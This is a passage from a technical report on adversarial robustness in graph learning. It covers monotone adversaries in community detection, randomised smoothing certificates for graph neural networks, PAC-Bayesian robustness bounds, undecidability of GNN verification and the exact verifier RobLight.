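When d is fixed, edge and node corruption are more similar than they appear in the table. Ding and colleagues (2023) repeatedly delete the node with the most links and a randomly chosen neighbour. This removes few nodes in total and limits the number of edges attached to the remaining corrupted nodes, so they can then run an algorithm that tolerates corrupted edges.

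### Helpful changes that make recovery harder

A monotone adversary may add any number of edges within communities and delete any number between them, but may make no other changes. Moitra, Perry and Wein (2015), in *How Robust are Reconstruction Thresholds for Community Detection?*, prove that for every d > 1 there are values of λ above the threshold for which these changes make weak recovery impossible for any algorithm, even though each change seems to make the communities clearer.

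Their adversary looks for nodes that have exactly two links, both to the other community, and deletes both links. Each link is misleading on its own, but together they correctly connect two members of the same community. If λ = 0.6, a link crosses between communities 20% of the time, so the two ends of a path through a two-link node share a label with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Removing every path with two crossings eliminates 4% of these paths and lowers that probability to 0.64/0.96 = 66.7% for the rest. The graph then has fewer connections, and the remaining paths carry less information. When links are noisier, the adversary deletes only some of the eligible pairs, since a predictable pattern of deletions could itself reveal the communities.

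This is consistent with Hopkins and colleagues' theorem, which covers only a limited number of edits. The adversary deletes a constant share of all edges, and that share must exceed the η that the theorem allows for the same d and λ.

Moitra and colleagues show that an algorithm based on semidefinite programming achieves weak recovery farther above the threshold, whatever the monotone changes. They find a similar tradeoff in a simpler problem, guessing the label at the root of a tree from the labels at its leaves. A majority vote over all the leaves works down to the threshold, but a monotone adversary can defeat it. Taking majorities level by level needs a stronger signal, but it works even against an adversary who can replace every branch that begins with a change of label.

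Liu and Moitra's guarantee covers corrupted nodes and monotone changes together. Corrupted edges are harder to combine with monotone changes if the corruption budget is a share of all edges in the final graph. A monotone adversary could add on the order of n edges by linking about √n members of one community to one another. The budget would then be large enough to erase every edge among the remaining nodes.

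### Why the concentration bounds allow this

On the order of √n edits are enough to change a typical yes-or-no answer about a sparse graph, far fewer than the ηn edits the attacker is allowed. The earlier bound for independent edges applies here because the edges of the block model are independent once the labels are fixed. For graphs with a million nodes and an average degree of 6, the bound implies that about 5,450 edits, or 0.18% of the edges, can move 90% of graphs into any set of graphs with probability 1/2.

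Those edits are enough to reverse a yes-or-no answer about the whole graph, such as whether it has more edges than usual. But the attacker can use them to disconnect only about 900 individual nodes, less than 0.1% of the total. The overlap is harder to change because it averages over a million labels. A single label is still easy to change, but the attacker doesn't have enough edits to disconnect most nodes.

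### The loss that no algorithm can avoid

The same attack gives a lower limit on the damage. Suppose that the attacker picks ηn/d nodes at random and deletes all their links, which takes about ηn deletions. Any algorithm can only guess the labels of these nodes, so they add nothing to the overlap on average. The remaining nodes form a block model with a slightly lower average degree, where no algorithm can do better than OPT. The overlap on the whole graph is therefore at most about

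(1 − η/d) · OPT.

With d = 3 and η = 0.03, the attacker isolates 1% of the nodes and lowers the best possible overlap by at least 1%. So some loss proportional to η is unavoidable. The same reasoning applies to corrupted nodes, so the O(μ) term in Liu and Moitra's bound has the right order.

Hopkins and colleagues' theorem shows that the loss goes to zero as η does, but not that it shrinks in proportion to η. For a fixed number of rounds, their bound on how much edited edges can harm belief propagation is of order √η, which is larger than η when η is small.

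Near the threshold, an attacker can do far more damage by adding random links between the two communities than by isolating nodes. With the Cora rates, the threshold formula implies that adding about 0.17n such links, or 9% of the number of edges, brings the graph down to the threshold and makes weak recovery impossible. Deleting the same number of edges would isolate only about 4% of the nodes.

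## Guarantees for graph neural networks, and the limits of checking them

The guarantees for community recovery assume that a known random model produced the graph. Someone who relies on a trained GNN has a real graph and wants to know whether a few edits to it could change a particular prediction. A certificate can rule this out within a stated limit on the edits. One way to get a certificate is randomised smoothing, which uses only the GNN's predictions and so works for any GNN, on single nodes or whole graphs.

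### A majority vote over noisy graphs

Smoothing builds a new classifier around a trained one, called the base classifier. The new classifier makes many noisy copies of the graph by randomly adding and removing edges, runs the base classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. The certificate applies to the new classifier, not the base classifier.

To see why the vote is stable, suppose the noise flips each pair with probability 10%, and the base classifier answers A on 97% of the noisy copies. If an attacker adds one edge, the share of noisy copies containing that edge rises ninefold, from 10% to 90%. In the worst case, all the votes against A come from these copies, so their share also rises ninefold, from 3% to 27%, and A still wins with 73%. If A had started with 94%, the votes against it could have grown from 6% to 54%, and there would be no certificate.

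*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) carries out this calculation for any number of edits. It groups the noisy graphs by how many of the edited pairs the noise has flipped. The attack multiplies the probability of every graph in a group by the same factor. The worst possible base classifier votes against A in the groups that grow most, so the procedure assigns the votes against A to those groups first, until none are left. If these votes make up less than half of the total after the attack, the attack cannot change the answer. With r edits there are only r + 1 groups, however large the graph. An earlier method needed up to about n⁴ groups for a graph of n nodes.

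Nobody can run the model on every possible noisy graph, so Bojchevski and colleagues sample a million and use the results to compute a lower limit on the share of all possible noisy graphs that the model labels A. The resulting certificate holds with 99% confidence.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*, prove that such a certificate is tight, meaning that no method can certify more edits under the same noise from the vote shares alone. For any larger perturbation, some base classifier has vote shares consistent with the known limits, yet its majority vote changes or ties. In the example with one added edge, that classifier votes against A only when the edge is present. A real GNN is unlikely to behave this way, so its majority vote may withstand more edits than the certificate covers, but proving this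 would require information about the model beyond its votes.

### Separate rates for adding and deleting edges

Using the same flip rate for every pair of nodes adds too many random links to a sparse graph. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that in Cora-ML, where nodes average six links, a flip rate of 1% adds about 28 random links to every node. A lower rate would preserve the graph, but the certificate would cover almost no changes. Even at 1%, according to a calculation made for this report, the certificate covers only two flips if all million noisy copies get the same label.

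To fix this, they delete existing edges at one rate and add missing ones at a much lower rate. In one experiment, they deleted each existing edge with probability 40% and added each missing edge with probability 0.002%. The table, calculated for this report, compares four noise settings on a graph the size of Cora-ML. Its last two columns give the share of votes that A needs for a certificate against a single edit.

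| Deletion rate | Addition rate | Real links kept per node, of 6 | Random links added per node | Share needed for one deletion | Share needed for one addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5.9 | 28 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.4 | 281 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 40% | 0.002% | 3.6 | 0.06 | 80% | 99.998% |
| 60% | 0.002% | 2.4 | 0.06 | 70% | 83.3% |

With separate rates, deletions become much easier to certify, while additions can become harder. Noisy copies of the original graph almost never contain the edge that the attacker adds, so the votes provide little information about how that edge would affect the model's output. When the deletion rate is above one half, the noise usually removes the new edge, so the requirement in the last row is only 83.3%. But certifying two additions at these rates again requires about 99.997%, because the noise removes both new edges only 36% of the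 time.

In experiments by Bojchevski and colleagues, too, additions were the hardest edits to certify. They attribute this to most nodes having so few links that a few new ones to another class can outweigh them. If these new links also change a node's most likely class, a certificate that covered them would guarantee over-robustness.

Certificates against deletions can also help when the attacker adds edges. Suppose the observed graph contains five edges that an attacker added. The clean graph is five deletions away, so a certificate for five deletions proves that the model would have given the same answer on the clean graph. For this purpose, Bojchevski and colleagues use noise that only deletes edges, which increases the share of nodes they can certify.

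Their detailed figures are for yes-or-no node features, which are also sparse. With a GCN and a single flip rate of 10%, the average certificate covered about two changes. With separate rates of 80% for deletions and 1% for additions, it covered 12.7 deletions or 4.9 additions. They report that separate rates help even more for edges, but conclude that none of the GNNs they tested is really robust, especially to edge changes.

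### What the certified sizes show

Wang and colleagues use a single flip rate and let the attacker add or delete edges. They report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the smoothed model labels correctly and with a certificate of the required size. They test a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GNN that adds up the numbers held by each node's neighbours, on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules with two possible labels.

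| Dataset and model | Up to 5 edge changes | Up to 10 | Up to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| MUTAG, GIN | 45% | 45% | 40% |

These numbers are less impressive than they look. An average MUTAG molecule has 18 atoms and about 20 bonds, so 15 changes could replace most of its structure. A classifier that always predicts the more common label would be right at least half the time, whatever the edits, and the smoothed GIN's certified accuracy is below that classifier's accuracy at every size in the table.

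Cora has seven topics, so a constant answer would do much worse there, but the amount of noise is still a concern. By a calculation made for this report, certifying 15 changes with a single rate requires flipping more than 20% of the pairs, even if a million noisy copies all get the same label. That gives the target paper over 500 random links in addition to its few real ones, so the votes can hardly depend on which papers it cites. This would also explain why certified accuracy falls by only six percentage points between 5 and 15 changes, since changing links has little effect on a model that makes little use of them.

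### Expected robustness to feature changes

A smoothing certificate has to be computed separately for each input. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, instead derive a bound for a whole model from its weights. They define a model's vulnerability as the probability that a perturbation within the budget moves its output by more than a threshold σ. For a GCN with T layers, when the attacker can change each node's features by up to ε, their bound is

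vulnerability ≤ ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_T‖ · ε · ŵ / σ.

Here ‖W_i‖ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the i-th weight matrix, and it limits how much that layer can magnify a change. The formula depends on the graph only through ŵ, which measures how much of the change can reach one node. A step between nodes of degrees a and b has weight 1/√(ab), and the weight of a walk is the product of the weights of its steps. Adding the weights of all walks of T − 1 steps from a node gives that node's total, and ŵ is the largest total for any node.

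Abbahaddou and colleagues interpret this as showing that sparser graphs are more robust because they have fewer walks, but the formula doesn't quite support that. If every node has the same degree, the total for each node is exactly 1, however dense the graph. Uneven degrees matter more. For example, in a two-layer network on a star with 100 outer nodes, the total for the centre is 10.

They did not publish numerical values of the bound, but simple cases show that it can be very loose. The bound led them to design GCORN, a GCN whose training pushes the weight matrices towards orthonormality. Orthonormal matrices preserve Euclidean lengths, but the row sums in the formula can still be large. In a random 64-by-64 orthonormal matrix, a typical row sum is about 6.4. With two such layers and ŵ = 1, the bound exceeds 100% once ε is more than about a fortieth of σ.

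The bound for a GIN replaces ε · ŵ with BTΔ + ε, where ε is the attacker's budget, B limits the size of the features, T is the number of layers and Δ is the largest degree in the graph. This sum stays positive even when ε is zero and the attacker can't change anything. With B = 1, T = 3 and Δ = 10, the sum is 30 + ε, so the attacker's budget hardly affects the result.

A third bound covers edge changes in a GCN. It multiplies the norm of the whole feature matrix by the size of the change to the adjacency matrix, which is 1 for a single new edge. For Cora, with each paper's features scaled to length 1 and two layers that preserve lengths, the bound for one edge is at least 4.1/σ. If the outputs are probabilities, completely reversing one paper's prediction changes the output by only 1.41. The bound therefore gives no information about individual papers, even for one edge.

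GCORN nevertheless performed well in experiments. On Cora, it was 71.1% accurate when an attacker used the model's gradient to change node features, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary GCN. On the much larger OGBN-Arxiv citation network, it was only slightly more accurate, at 68.1% compared with 67.5%. It also had the highest accuracy in 8 of 12 tests with edge attacks. These results support the training method but do not show that the bound is accurate.

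Abbahaddou and colleagues also estimate vulnerability directly, by drawing perturbations uniformly at random and counting how often the output moves too far. This sampling can miss rare adversarial examples, as testing on random points missed them for the two concentric spheres.

### From training graphs to new graphs

A model can be robust on its training graphs but fragile on new ones. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, June 2026) bounds this gap in robustness for whole-graph classification. A PAC-Bayesian bound is smaller when adding random noise to the model's weights changes its outputs less.

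The robust margin of a training graph is the lead of the correct label's score over the next highest, after the worst perturbation. Up to constants and a logarithmic term, Liang and colleagues' bound is

robust error on new graphs ≤ share of training graphs with a robust margin of at most γ + T(B + ε) · s · ‖w‖ · √K / (γ√m).

Here m is the number of training graphs, K the number of labels and T the number of layers. Each node's feature vector has length at most B, and the attacker can change it by up to ε. The bound depends on the weights through their overall length ‖w‖ and through s, which limits how strongly the outputs respond to them. Unlike the law of robustness, it depends on the size of the weights, not their number.

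The formula includes almost nothing about the graph. The model combines neighbours using a normalised adjacency matrix whose norm is at most 1 for every graph, so the formula's last term is the same whether the attacker can change one edge or all of them. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this treats all patterns of edge changes alike. The attacker's edge budget affects only the robust margins on the training graphs. If the attacker can change every edge, a model that relies on edges to tell labels apart will have poor margins.

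Earlier bounds of this kind had h·log(Th) in place of K, where h is the width of the widest layer. With 64 units per layer, three layers and two labels, using K instead shrinks the last term by a factor of about 13. But the proof treats the change in the output as equal to its linear approximation at the original weights. This is exact only for a model that is linear in its weights, which a GNN with several layers is not. The improvement depends on this step, so it is not established unless the proof can work without it.

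Even if the theorem holds as stated, its bound is far too loose for existing graph datasets. For this report, we used the constants in the proof to calculate the last term for a three-layer network with two labels, five weight matrices of norm 1, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 1. The term falls below 100% only with roughly 290,000 training graphs. With the 188 molecules in MUTAG, it would be about 3,900%. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing how design choices affect the gap than for guaranteeing an error rate.

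### A question that no algorithm can always answer

One possible safety check is to determine whether any graph could make a model produce a forbidden output. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, prove that this problem is undecidable for whole-graph classifiers. No algorithm can solve it correctly for every network if the graphs can be arbitrarily large, with sufficiently high degree and sufficiently expressive node features. The result holds even for GNNs that sum neighbours' features and use ordinary ReLU networks.

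The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which mathematicians already knew to be undecidable. Given a set of tiles, each with one word on top and one below, the problem is to determine whether some sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same string on both rows. For example, a tile with "a" over "ab" followed by a tile with "ba" over "a" spells "aba" on both rows. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles, because there is no general limit on how long a solution might be.

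Sälzer and Lange encode a proposed solution to a tile puzzle as a graph. The solution is valid if every node satisfies certain linear conditions on its own features and the sum of its neighbours' features. A GNN can check these conditions by having each node output zero when its conditions hold and a positive number otherwise, so that the total over all nodes is zero only for a valid solution. An algorithm that could tell whether some graph makes the network output zero could therefore also tell whether any given tile puzzle has a solution.

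Robustness is the reverse of this question, because it requires that no graph fitting some description gets a wrong label. Verifying this kind of robustness is therefore also undecidable. The result rules out a single procedure that always finishes with the right answer, but it doesn't prevent someone from proving that a particular network is safe.

For node classifiers, Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem becomes decidable if the input graphs have a limited degree, meaning a maximum number of links per node. A classifier with T layers uses only the part of the graph within T steps of a node, and a degree limit leaves finitely many possible shapes for that part. This doesn't make the check practical, because with a limit of 10 links per node and four layers, that part can contain up to 8,201 nodes. Sälzer and Lange also leave open some cases between those they prove decidable and those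 they prove undecidable.

### Checking one graph exactly

If the attacker starts from a given graph and can change only a limited number of edges, there are finitely many perturbed graphs, so an algorithm could in principle try them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical. For a graph with 33 nodes, about the average in the protein dataset ENZYMES, an attacker can change exactly five node pairs in roughly 300 billion ways.

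*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) states that deciding whether an attack exists is NP-complete, even for a fixed GNN. A proposed attack is easy to check, but no known algorithm can always find one, or rule one out, in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

Their solver, RobLight, tries to avoid most of the search. It starts by treating every edge that the attacker could change as undecided, then repeats three steps:

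- It sets all undecided edges back to their original state and runs the GNN. If the label has changed, it has found an attack.
- Otherwise, it calculates upper and lower limits on each number in the network, whichever way the undecided edges turn out. If the original label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest, no attack exists in this branch.
- If neither test settles the matter, it picks an undecided edge, usually one close to the target node, and searches separately with that edge changed and unchanged. Changing it uses up one unit of the budget.

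Lu and colleagues tested four-layer GNNs on Cora, where the attacker could delete 1, 2, 5 or 10 edges but could not add any. Testing each of Cora's 2,708 papers with all four limits gave 10,832 problems for each way of combining neighbours. RobLight and an earlier exact solver, GNNev, had five minutes for each problem. The table shows each solver's average time over the problems it finished.

| How the GNN combines neighbours | Solved by RobLight | Average time | Solved by GNNev | Average time |
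|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10,826 | 0.22 s | 8,122 | 23 s |
| Maximum | 10,813 | 0.36 s | 7,092 | 94 s |
| Mean | 10,832 | 0.11 s | 7,473 | 24 s |

RobLight can also find the exact number of deletions that each prediction withstands. For the GNN that sums over neighbours, deleting one edge could change the prediction for 580 papers, or 21%. The predictions for another 664 withstood between one and seven deletions, and RobLight classed 1,447, or 53%, as fully robust. It ran out of time on the other 17. Unlike smoothing certificates, these results are exact and apply to the original model.

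But deletion is a fairly easy case. Lu and colleagues treated citations as one-way links, so the average paper had only two incoming links for the attacker to remove. Allowing additions would give the attacker thousands of new options for each paper. Lu and colleagues allowed both additions and deletions only when classifying whole graphs, using the small molecules of MUTAG and the proteins of ENZYMES, with at most five changes. RobLight could also handle four-layer networks on these graphs, but the task was harder because it had to track every node, not just those around one node.

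RobLight's search also remains exponential. Even with all its shortcuts, it made about 2^(0.29F) recursive calls on the Cora problems in one comparison, where F is the number of edges the attacker could change, and each call took about 0.005 milliseconds on average. If these averages held for larger problems, a problem with 100 such edges would take about an hour, and one with 150 would take more than two years.
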